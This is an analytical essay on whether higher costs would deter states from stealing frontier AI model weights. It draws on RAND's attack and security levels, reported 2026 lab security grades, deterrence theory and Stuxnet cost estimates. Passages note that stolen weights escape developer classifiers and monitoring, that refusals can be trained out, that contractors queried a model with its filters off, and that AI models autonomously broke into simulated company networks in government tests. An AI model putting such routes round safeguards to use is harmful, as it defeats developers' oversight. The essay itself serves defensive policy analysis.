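# Would Higher Attacker Costs Change a State's Decision to Steal Frontier AI Weights?

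## Model weights, state attackers and the present level of defence

An advanced AI model is stored as a file of numbers called its weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily to produce this file, keep it on servers they own or rent, and sell access to the model over the internet without sharing the file. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Security researchers and former officials have warned for several years that foreign intelligence services will try to steal these files. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable models of their time, whether or not the company has released them.

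Most proposals for preventing the theft of model weights would have companies improve their security, making theft harder and more expensive. This is a familiar way to deter criminal gangs, but it is harder to tell whether it would deter a state, which can spend far more, already employs hackers, and may want the model for reasons that have little to do with money. A state's decision depends on what the operation costs, which hacking tools it would expose, how other countries might react, and what the weights would be worth to it. No state has published how it weighs these factors, so outsiders have to infer this from formal models, past espionage cases and expert judgement.

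### What a copy gives a thief

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them in tiny steps over vast quantities of text until the model predicts that text well. Further training shapes how it answers questions, writes code or declines requests. The weights hold nearly everything a user would recognise as the model's ability, and the program that runs them is short by comparison.

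*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that theft is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word; three words make about four tokens). At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are old and frontier training now costs far more, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

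The developer also loses control of a stolen copy, because many safeguards are not in the weights. The developer checks who its customers are, keeps logs, closes suspicious accounts, and runs separate filters, or classifiers, that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. For example, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the generally available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organisations could use, but came with broader classifiers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

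Refusals are a partial exception, because developers train them into the weights and a stolen copy keeps them. But a thief can train them out. Researchers have repeatedly done this with open-weight models, whose weights are public, using little data or computing power.

The thief still needs chips to run the model, and needs more of them if more people or automated agents are to use it. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND lists only these two requirements, but in practice someone must also write the software that spreads a very large model over many chips and keeps it running. A state with its own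 AI industry has people who can do this, but a criminal group or a poorer state may not.

Large weight files are harder to steal because an attacker has to move a lot of data out of a data centre unnoticed. RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes and expected later models to be much larger. But customers expect to reach the model at any hour, so the company cannot simply keep the weights on a machine with no network connection.

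### RAND's scales of attack and defence

Most of the vocabulary for comparing attackers with defences comes from the same study. RAND grades attacking operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and gives a rough size for each grade. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should withstand operations in the grade with the same number.

| Grade | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching defence |
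|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
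| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 experts, years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The grade describes an operation rather than the country behind it. An intelligence service that routinely runs OC4 operations can mount OC5 operations only against the few targets it cares about most, and RAND describes OC5 operations as infrequent even for the most advanced states. An OC5 operation has ten times the workforce and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. By comparison, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to all its cyber operations in 2020. The $1 billion OC5 budget is a ceiling on resources rather than a price, because a state that has already paid for staff, tools and access spends much less on one more operation.

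RAND built the scales mainly from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had done so earlier. Six came from government national security posts, six from the wider security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. With their help, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from stolen passwords to bribery to armed break-in. It scored each from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation of a given grade would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the attack it guards against, and made adjustments after further rounds of expert comment. RAND rated eight of the 38 methods as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and these account for much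 of what separates SL4 and SL5 from the levels below.

The scores reflect both whether the attacker could carry out the method and whether it would be willing to, given the cost and the risk. This matters for any argument about deterrence, because a reader cannot separate the judgement about the state's decision from the judgement about its skill.

The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed most about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from physical traces such as a machine's emissions, and about whether some attackers have a ready supply of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. RAND suspects that its scores tend to be too low, partly because the most capable services use methods that outsiders discover only years later. The scales are therefore less reliable for the attackers that matter most here than for criminals.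 SL5 is an informed guess about what would stop the strongest attackers, and it would require isolation and physical protection well beyond normal commercial practice.

### Where the companies stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company at SL3 can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the newspaper got the grade from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House National Security Council and has since examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

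Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also criticised the companies, saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She is not a wholly independent source, since RAND thanks her among the experts who contributed to the 2024 study.

Anthropic disputed the account and objected, according to Faisal, that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot see much of what determines a grade, such as how many employees can read the full weights or how quickly the security team notices an odd transfer. A reviewer without access could grade too high or too low. The exact grade is somewhat doubtful for this reason, and because Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

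Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes an appendix on weight security. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company designed its current protections, under an internal standard called ASL-3, to defend against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together new zero-days. Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of defending against both.

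Anthropic's stated scope is fairly consistent with the reported grade. RAND's OC3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company that defends against the syndicates but not the more sophisticated insiders could plausibly fall just short of SL3. This is an inference from two published definitions, and Anthropic's actual controls may be better or worse than its stated scope suggests.

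The appendix lists ten nontrivial controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network, two-person approval for any access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. It also gives three reasons to expect the problem to grow: new computing sites come online at providers whose security varies, attackers gain from better AI faster than defences mature, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes the other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

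The weights under this protection include those of "Model 2", an internal system that Anthropic has disclosed but does not plan to release. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz drew attention to this disclosure in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). He thought the model's theft would be extremely bad and judged the ASL-3 precautions inadequate for it.

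In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has also built prototype environments cut off from outside networks, mostly to measure how much they would slow its staff, and gave less attention to physical security. In May the company had written that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In the same document, Anthropic describes its current defences as strong against most attackers and declines to promise any particular level of protection against future ones.

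There is less public evidence on OpenAI, and most of it comes from the reported reviews and Rosen's statement. There is little reason to think OpenAI is far ahead. Anthropic has said that no developer meets the bar, which includes OpenAI, but Anthropic is a competitor and so an imperfect source on this.

### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by about thirty governments, reported no known case of such theft as of December 2025.

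Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak shows signs of an intelligence service's involvement. Meta had already shared its weights with outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers.

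The nearest thing to weight theft at a frontier developer in 2026 was a case of unauthorised use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. For roughly two weeks they could query Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, but they never had the weights. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would not have stopped someone with a copy of the weights from using the model.

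The absence of publicly known thefts offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and a victim that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them. Frontier models have been worth stealing for only a few years, so a successful theft in 2025 might well still be secret.

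AI labs have been recruiting from US intelligence to counter state espionage, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA, as Constantin reported in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Intelligence experience helps but does not guarantee security. On the same day as the SL3 report, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspect hackers with ties to China of using an AI-powered tool to break into several government agencies. The targets included sensitive networks that the CIA and the FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

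## What it means for cost to change a state's decision

Higher costs change a state's decision only when they exceed what the state is willing to pay. An intelligence service willing to pay up to $100 million for a model's weights would still steal them if the developer raised the cost of the theft from $5 million to $50 million. Whether better security deters a state therefore depends on how much the state is willing to pay and on which parts of its calculation a defender can change.

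### The decision rule

For a state that weighs gains against losses, an attempt is worth making when

pV > C + B + qD

| Symbol | Meaning | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the operation yields a usable copy of the weights | Mainly the developer |
| V | Added value: what the weights would give the state beyond what it could get by its best other route | Mainly the state itself and its rivals |
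| C | Marginal cost: what one more operation costs a state that has already paid for its staff, tools and access | Mainly the developer |
| B | Expected capability burn: the future use of tools, software flaws and access routes that the state expects to lose because the operation exposes them | The developer and the security industry |
| q | The chance that someone catches the operation and identifies the state behind it | The developer and friendly intelligence services |
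| D | The damage that the response would do to the state | Governments |

The rule comes from adding up what an attempt is worth on average. The state incurs C whether or not it succeeds, gains V with probability p, and suffers D with probability q. B is already an average over good and bad outcomes, so it isn't multiplied by a probability. The total is pV − C − B − qD. Doing nothing is worth zero, because V excludes whatever the state could get another way, so the attempt is worthwhile when the total is above zero. All six quantities are the state's own estimates before it acts, and V, C, B and D must be in the same unit, usually money. D must also allow for the possibility that the victim's government identifies the culprit and then does very little.

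Deterrence theorists have long used rules like this one. *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* (Yamashita) describes a formula by the political scientist Alexander George, in which an aggressor holds back if the probability of retaliation multiplied by the losses it would bring exceeds the probability of no retaliation multiplied by the benefit of attacking. In this formula, the aggressor gets the benefit only if nobody retaliates. That makes sense for an invasion, which retaliation might reverse, but a state that steals weights keeps them even if the victim identifies and sanctions it. A rule for weight theft therefore needs separate probabilities for success and identification.

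The model in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) is a closer match. In it, the attacker multiplies the benefit of winning by the probability of winning, subtracts the cost of fighting, and attacks if the result is better than the status quo. The defender does not know how much the attacker values the status quo, so it can only make an attack less likely. Anyone defending model weights does not know V, so they too can only make theft less likely.

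Moving everything except C to one side gives the state's reservation price, the highest operation cost at which an attempt is still worth making:

reservation price = pV − B − qD

Some invented figures show how this works. Let V be 1,000 units, p 0.3, B 40, q 0.5 and D 100. The reservation price is 300 − 40 − 50, or 210. If the operation costs 60, the state goes ahead, and it still goes ahead if the developer triples the cost to 180. It stops if the cost quadruples to 240. The developer could also leave the cost at 60 and work on another term:

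- Cutting p from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the reservation price to 10, and the state stops.
- Raising B from 40 to 200 lowers it to 50, and the state stops.
- Raising q from 0.5 to certainty lowers it only to 160, and the state goes ahead. With a response this mild, even perfect detective work does not deter it.

A defence can thus work through p, C, B or q, but the more the state values the weights, the lower p, its chance of success, must be to deter it. The state stops once p falls below (C + B + qD)/V, which is 0.15 in the example. If the weights were worth ten times as much, p would have to fall below 0.015.

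A single defense can change several terms at once. Cutting the weights off from outside networks lowers p and raises C, because the attacker may now need an insider or tampered hardware. It may also raise B by forcing the attacker to use rarer tools. The attacker can respond by spending more to raise p again. The rule therefore applies to each plan separately, and a state gives up only when no plan passes. In RAND's grades, making an OC3 operation hopeless does not deter a state that would find an OC4 operation worth the higher cost.

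### Denial and punishment

The American scholar Glenn Snyder named the two standard ways of deterring an opponent. According to *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025), Snyder argued in a 1960 essay that a state could deter either by threatening to hurt an opponent afterwards, which he called deterrence by punishment, or by having "the capability to deny the other party any gains", which he called deterrence by denial. By denial he meant military forces strong enough to stop an enemy from taking territory.

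In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye applied both ideas to hacking. He defined deterrence as dissuading people by "making them believe that the costs to them will exceed their expected benefit". In his account, denial includes using up the attacker's time and resources as well as blocking the attack. Punishment need not involve hacking and can range from public naming to sanctions to military force.

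In the decision rule, punishment is qD and denial works mainly through p and C. Capability burn (B) could count as either. Nye points out that a victim who publishes an attacker's code, so that others can patch the flaws it uses, punishes the attacker without having to know who it is. Counting B with denial is simpler, though, because the attacker loses the tool once anyone finds and fixes the flaw, whatever the finder's motive. Yamashita quotes Snyder as accepting that no absolutely sharp line separates punishment from denial, and *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* treats cost infliction as a form of deterrence between the two.

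The distinction between denial and punishment still matters because they depend on different actors. A developer can practise denial by itself, and denial works even if nobody ever identifies the attacker. Punishment requires attribution, meaning enough confidence about who was responsible to act, and a government willing to do so. A company can supply evidence but can do little to punish a foreign state.

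Many strategists consider denial more reliable than punishment. Rushby's survey cites Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman for this view, and Nakao cites two empirical studies that found denial more effective in war. Yamashita, drawing on a 1959 monograph by Snyder, gives part of the reason. A threatened punishment may be terrible, but the defender may hesitate to carry it out for fear of retaliation. Resistance hurts the attacker less but is much more certain, and the attacker can estimate it more easily because official information about armed forces is plentiful.

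This last advantage mostly disappears for AI weights. Outsiders know much less about a company's network than about an army's tank divisions, and Nye notes that attackers may not fully understand the layout of the networks they enter. Denial also depends heavily on the relative strength of the two sides. In Nakao's model, the defender's chance of winning is its strength raised to some power, divided by the sum of both sides' strengths, each raised to the same power. With Nakao's illustrative exponent of 3, a defender with a quarter of the attacker's strength wins about 1.5% of the time. The chance rises to 11% with half the attacker's strength, 50% with equal strength, and 89% with twice the attacker's strength. A badly outmatched defender therefore gains very little from its first improvements, and Nakao concludes that it deters best by putting all its resources into punishment.

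Nobody has shown that network intrusion follows this curve, which comes from a theory of battle. But its general shape is plausible, because closing one of several open routes hardly affects an attacker who can use the others. If it holds, a developer at or just below SL3 could make several real improvements before p changed much for a top-tier state (one able to mount an OC5 operation). Nye reaches a similar view without a model. He expects good defences to stop most unsophisticated attackers, but he expects at least some operations by a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences. In a later column, The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, he argued that effective defence combined with the threat of punishment can still influence major powers' calculations.

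Nye adds two other means of dissuasion, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that an attack also hurts the attacker because the two economies depend on each other. His example is a Chinese attack on the US power grid, which would damage China's own economy even if nobody retaliated. Entanglement probably does little to discourage weight theft, because copying a file doesn't damage anything the thief relies on. Norms dissuade states because violating them damages a state's reputation, so they belong in D and need some attribution. Governments have spied on one another for centuries, and it would be hard to attach the same stigma to copying a file as to using poison gas.

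### Preventing, deterring, delaying and displacing

In discussions of AI security, "stopping" a theft often refers to quite different outcomes. The state may try and fail (prevention), decide not to try (deterrence), try later (delay), or turn to another target or method (displacement).

The distinction between prevention and deterrence also comes from Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Yamashita quotes Snyder's view that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces its capability to do harm. A secret safeguard can prevent a theft but cannot deter one, because the attacker's estimate of p does not change until the operation fails. A convincing bluff might deter an attacker even if it could not prevent the theft.

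One argument for denial, which Rushby takes from *Beyond deterrence* (2023), is that a defender can demonstrate its defences in exercises more easily than it can prove its willingness to punish. A navy can invite observers to watch its missiles work, but a developer faces a dilemma because describing its controls in detail helps the people trying to get round them. Anthropic's redactions to its published list of controls probably help prevent theft, but they leave a foreign intelligence service to guess how well the controls work.

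If a state tries repeatedly to steal the weights and fails, the defence has prevented the theft so far but has not deterred the state. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. Failure by itself does not make the next attempt less worthwhile. On average, the state needs 1/p attempts and the whole campaign costs (C + B + qD)/p, which is less than V exactly when the first attempt was worthwhile. Repeated failure deters the state only if it changes one of these terms. The state may learn that p is lower than it thought, run short of unexposed tools, or find that the victim's government has lost patience.

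A state that could steal a model now may choose to wait for a better one. Suppose an intelligence service has one hidden route into a developer's network and expects to lose it on first use. If the next model would be worth twice as much as the current one, and the other costs and benefits are small and stay the same, waiting is the better choice as long as the route has a better than even chance of surviving until then. From outside, this delay looks the same as successful deterrence. A developer that rebuilds its network often may prompt an earlier theft, because the service has less reason to save a route it expects to lose soon. Rebuilding may still be worthwhile, since it may close the route before the service acts.

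Delaying a theft can reduce its value to the state. If a state's own developers would match the stolen model in a year, the theft gives it roughly a year's lead, and a six-month delay removes about half of that. A long enough delay can bring V below the cost of the operation, and the state then has no reason to try. Delay achieves much less if the state can use the time to prepare for a better model.

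A state that finds one AI company too hard to steal from might go elsewhere. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan's review in the military journal *per Concordiam*, compares denial to securing a parked car with cameras and locks, which makes thieves more likely to pick an easier car. This helps the car's owner but may not reduce theft on the street. The state might target a rival with a similar model, or a data-centre operator that stores a copy. It might instead turn to distillation, training its own model on the answers of the one it wants to copy. That would be a partial success for the defender, because the state would get only some of the model's abilities. If the state steals the weights of an equally capable rival model, only the first company benefits.

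Displacement also affects how to measure V. If two companies have equally good models and one has weaker security, the better-secured company's weights add almost nothing to what the state could get from the other. V for the better-secured company is then close to zero, and the company looks safe even though the state may be about to steal an equivalent model. To find out whether defence can make weight theft in general not worthwhile, analysts need to measure V against alternatives that involve no weight theft, such as training a model domestically, using an open-weight one or distilling.

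A state that appears never to have tried to steal weights may have judged the theft too costly, but it may also have a good enough model already, lack the chips to run a stolen one, or have succeeded without anyone noticing. Nye raises this problem about an attack on the American power grid that officials had predicted for years but that had not happened. He warns that it is difficult to credit deterrence in any particular case, because that requires working out what would have happened without it. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts of frontier weights is therefore very weak evidence that current defences deter anyone.

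### Objections to treating the state as a calculating actor

**When an agency's budget is fixed, the cost of stealing the weights is what it gives up elsewhere.** An intelligence service that will spend its whole budget this year gains nothing by saving money on one operation, so a higher C might not deter it if C counts only payroll and equipment. But the service still has to choose between targets, so C should count what the same people would have achieved elsewhere. If a team that costs $10 million a year would otherwise be collecting diplomatic secrets that its government values at $50 million, using it on the weights costs $50 million. If the team would otherwise sit idle, the cost is close to zero.

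A fixed budget therefore changes how C is measured, but C stays in the rule. Nye also assumes a fixed budget when he writes that attackers have limited time and resources, and RAND's view that even leading states reserve OC5 operations for a few targets implies that states rank their targets in some way. Higher costs deter a service with a fixed budget when they push the weights below other targets on its list. This is hard to achieve if the government ranks frontier AI near the top, and a government that cares enough can also increase the budget.

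**Officials are rewarded for collecting secrets and do not bear the diplomatic consequences.** A hacking unit gets the credit for a stolen model, while the foreign ministry deals with the expelled diplomats and the sanctions. If the unit decides alone and ignores the response entirely, qD drops out of the rule, and the reservation price in the invented example rises from 210 to 260. Nye offers some support for this, writing that states are complex organisations rather than single rational actors, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. He says the same of the Chinese army's cyber units and the country's economic ministries.

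But political leaders sometimes make the agencies take wider costs into account. Nye recounts that in 2009 the Chinese military urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. That was an open argument about finance, and a secret intelligence operation may never be debated in that way. An operation on the scale of OC5 probably needs approval from top leaders, which would bring D back into the decision, but a smaller one might not need it.

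The objection hardly applies to capability burn, because a unit that loses a valuable software flaw or a long-held access route loses its own means of collecting secrets and earning credit. If officials care only about collection, defences that expose their tools should influence them more than threats against their country.

**Leaders misjudge V.** No government knows what a stolen frontier model would be worth to it, and many leaders have misjudged far more familiar things. Nye notes that most European leaders in 1914 expected a short war with limited costs. Rushby's survey includes defence analyst Paul Davis's warning against assuming that an adversary calculates expected value at all.

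The rule predicts a state's behaviour from the V its leaders believe in, so it still holds when they misjudge V. Misjudgement does make the rule harder to use, and the errors probably do not cancel out, because the states most likely to attempt a theft are those with the highest estimates, and these will include states that have overestimated. A defence that makes theft not worthwhile on a realistic estimate of V may therefore fail to deter a government that is overexcited about AI. A government that underestimates AI may also pass up a theft that would have been worthwhile.

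Fear may affect a state's decision more than excitement does. The rule treats a 10% chance of gaining 1,000 as equal to a certain gain of 100, but a government that expects disaster if it does nothing may accept much worse odds. Nye describes how the US embargo before Pearl Harbor led Japan's leaders to fear strangulation if they did not take a risky step. A state convinced that a rival's AI will soon leave it defenceless could reason the same way. V should therefore include losses avoided as well as advantages gained. Even then, the rule will overestimate how easily costs deter a frightened state, because V does not capture its greater willingness to gamble.

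Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, and the political scientist Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that deterrence is the wrong foundation for American policy on hacking below the level of armed conflict. *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2017) summarises the reasoning. Deterrence aims to avoid contact between opponents by threatening force, but computer networks connect everyone, so contact never stops. Skilled attackers can hide who they are, so there is nobody obvious to punish. States that hold back lose ground to those that do not. Fischerkeller and Harknett recommend operating against adversaries continuously, an approach now known as persistent engagement.

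In *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (C4ISRNET, 2017), Harknett said he was "fighting a paradigm". By 2018 US Cyber Command had adopted much of his approach. The sceptics of nuclear-style deterrence in cyberspace are a fairly broad group. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, Pijpers and Arnold count Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, among them.

Fischerkeller and Harknett's argument is strongest against deterrence by punishment. Stealing weights is espionage. It destroys nothing and injures nobody, so it falls well below the level at which threats of force are believable. If they are right, qD is small for most thefts. But the decision rule still applies without punishment, and persistent engagement works largely through the rule's other terms. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Cyber Command wanted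 to create enough friction to make adversaries move resources from attack to defence, and supporters expected that steadily frustrating adversaries' operations would have some deterrent effect. In the rule, this means raising C and B and lowering p. However, adversaries may treat such pressure as a challenge and step up their operations, according to the same article.

The theory does expose a weakness in the rule, which describes a single decision about a single operation. An intelligence service in constant contact with its targets may already be inside a developer's or supplier's network for reasons unrelated to model weights. If so, the state has already paid for much of the work by the time anyone proposes stealing the weights. It can't recover that money, so only the remaining cost counts toward the decision, and that may be far less than a newcomer would pay for the whole operation.

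## What the operation costs the attacker

The cost of stealing weights varies by state and depends on what the figure includes. Total cost covers everything the operation uses, including earlier spending on tools, staff and access that marginal cost leaves out. Opportunity cost is the value of what the same people and tools would otherwise have achieved.

Suppose an intelligence service has spent $40 million on a set of intrusion tools and pays a team $5 million a year. Using the team to target an AI company for a year costs another $1 million in rented servers, travel and informants. The total cost is $46 million. The marginal cost is $1 million, because the service would have owned the tools and paid the team anyway. But if the team has to abandon an operation against a foreign defence ministry, and the government values that operation at $30 million after expenses, the cost of the theft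 rises to $31 million, which is C in the decision rule.

### Reused tools and scarce people

Security specialists often judge a system by the price of breaking into it. For example, they might estimate that a tool for running code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND warns that this method misleads when the attacker is a state, because states maintain such tools and use them many times. If a state has already used a $500,000 tool in ten operations, using it in an eleventh costs nothing extra unless that use leads to the tool's discovery.

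The scale of state hacking supports this, because a service running hundreds of operations would not build separate tools for each one. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, which are hidden hardware or software that gives access later.

This argument has a limit, because some of the work is specific to the target. RAND describes OC5 operations as having dedicated teams that tailor their research to one organisation. AI companies run unusual hardware and software, so an intelligence service used to reading diplomats' email probably has to develop some new methods. It would pay the full cost of developing them for its first theft from an AI company, but might pay less for a second theft from a similar company.

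An OC5 operation needs specialists who are scarce, even in a country with many hackers. RAND reports that a former FBI director implied China has more than 175,000. The operation's 1,000 experts would be fewer than 1% of them, but most of those hackers could not do the work. Few people anywhere can find unknown flaws in data-centre hardware or get data out of a network with no outside connection. Training more takes years, so a government cannot quickly gain them by raising its budget. If it assigns these specialists to stealing a model's weights, it gives up whatever they would have collected from a rival's military or leadership.

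For this reason, what a service gives up to carry out the operation also changes with events. A service fighting a war has urgent uses for its best people, so it gives up more by diverting them.

Scarcity matters mainly for the largest operations. A big service has plenty of the people and tools that a routine intrusion needs, so the marginal cost may be close to zero. Companies at or just below SL3 cannot reliably stop an OC4 operation, so a top-tier state may not need its scarcest specialists to steal their weights. A defence that forced the state to use those specialists would raise C far more than one that added the same number of hours of ordinary work.

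### Reference points for scale

Nobody has published the cost of a state operation to steal model weights. The figures below, all from RAND, give only a rough sense of scale.

| Reference point | Amount | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for an OC4 operation | $10 million | A definition, not an observed price |
| Ceiling for an OC5 operation | $1 billion | A definition, not an observed price |
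| US Department of Defense cyber operations, 2020 | At least $3.7 billion, plus $2.6 billion for training | A published budget, but with no cost per operation |
| North Korea's cyber operations | About $400 million to $800 million | An allegation, based on a share of the military budget |

An OC5 operation at its maximum cost would exceed North Korea's entire alleged spending. The Pentagon's 2020 operations budget would have paid for three such operations, with little left over.

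The usual example of what state attackers can spend is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage repeats the usual figure for the attack, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

That estimate of Stuxnet's cost is poorly sourced. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) attributes it to an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump*, the newspaper's source had reportedly heard it from Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time of the operation, and the original range was $1 billion to $2 billion. The newspaper didn't show how the amount was calculated. Two well-known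 malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted it, and the security writer Graham Cluley wrote in *Stuxnet* that he found it hard to take seriously without an explanation.

Other estimates are far lower. Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, put development at about $10 million, according to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011). IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog*, reported from an event held by the security company Kaspersky, gave $100 million. Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* estimated that a core team of five to ten people wrote the software in six months. That is at most five person-years of work, or $2.5 million at a generous $500,000 per person per year.

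The estimates may differ so much because some cover only writing the code, while others include testing it on centrifuges, gathering intelligence and getting it into the plant. A reader commenting under Cluley's article says Raiu put the code at $20 million and the whole operation at $1 billion. That would reconcile the figures, but it is hearsay, so the billion-dollar figure is best treated as a rumour about the full operation.

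Stuxnet is also an imperfect comparison, because stealing weights does not require knowing how to damage centrifuges. However, *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analysis estimating that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and this finding may carry over to weight theft. Spending on secrecy is partly a choice, since a state that fears retaliation can spend more to lower q, the chance that someone catches and identifies it, while a state that doesn't care about exposure can spend less. Threats of punishment can therefore raise C even if they are never carried out.

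The amount an attacker would save by stealing the weights is also uncertain. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, and there seems to be no solid public figure for a frontier model in 2026. Gemini Ultra reportedly cost about $200 million to train in 2023. Assuming costs have doubled every year since, a frontier run would now cost about $1.6 billion. Brundage expected the cost of a training run to soon pass the $1 billion that Stuxnet supposedly cost, if it had not already.

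If the training run costs $1.6 billion, as guessed, an OC4 operation at its ceiling costs less than 1% of that, and an OC5 operation about 60%. Brundage hopes that good hardware and software design can make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them. At present, even RAND's largest operation costs less than recreating them, and marginal costs are lower still. But training cost is only a rough guide to the weights' value, because a state without enough advanced chips could not train the same model however much it spent.

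### What AI does to the price of an intrusion

Much of the cost of hacking is paying skilled people to look for weaknesses, write tools, try them and work out why they failed. AI models can now do a good deal of this by themselves.

The clearest evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network and imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in AISI's earlier tests, the designers did not leave a weak route for models to find.

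OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated AISI network on all 12 attempts without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

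An easier AISI network, The Last Ones, allows a rough comparison with human labour. In April, Bowley (2026) estimated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that each success by Claude Mythos Preview cost about $2,900 to $3,500, because the model finished only three of its ten attempts. A human expert would have been cheaper, needing 14 hours and charging $1,750 to $2,625.

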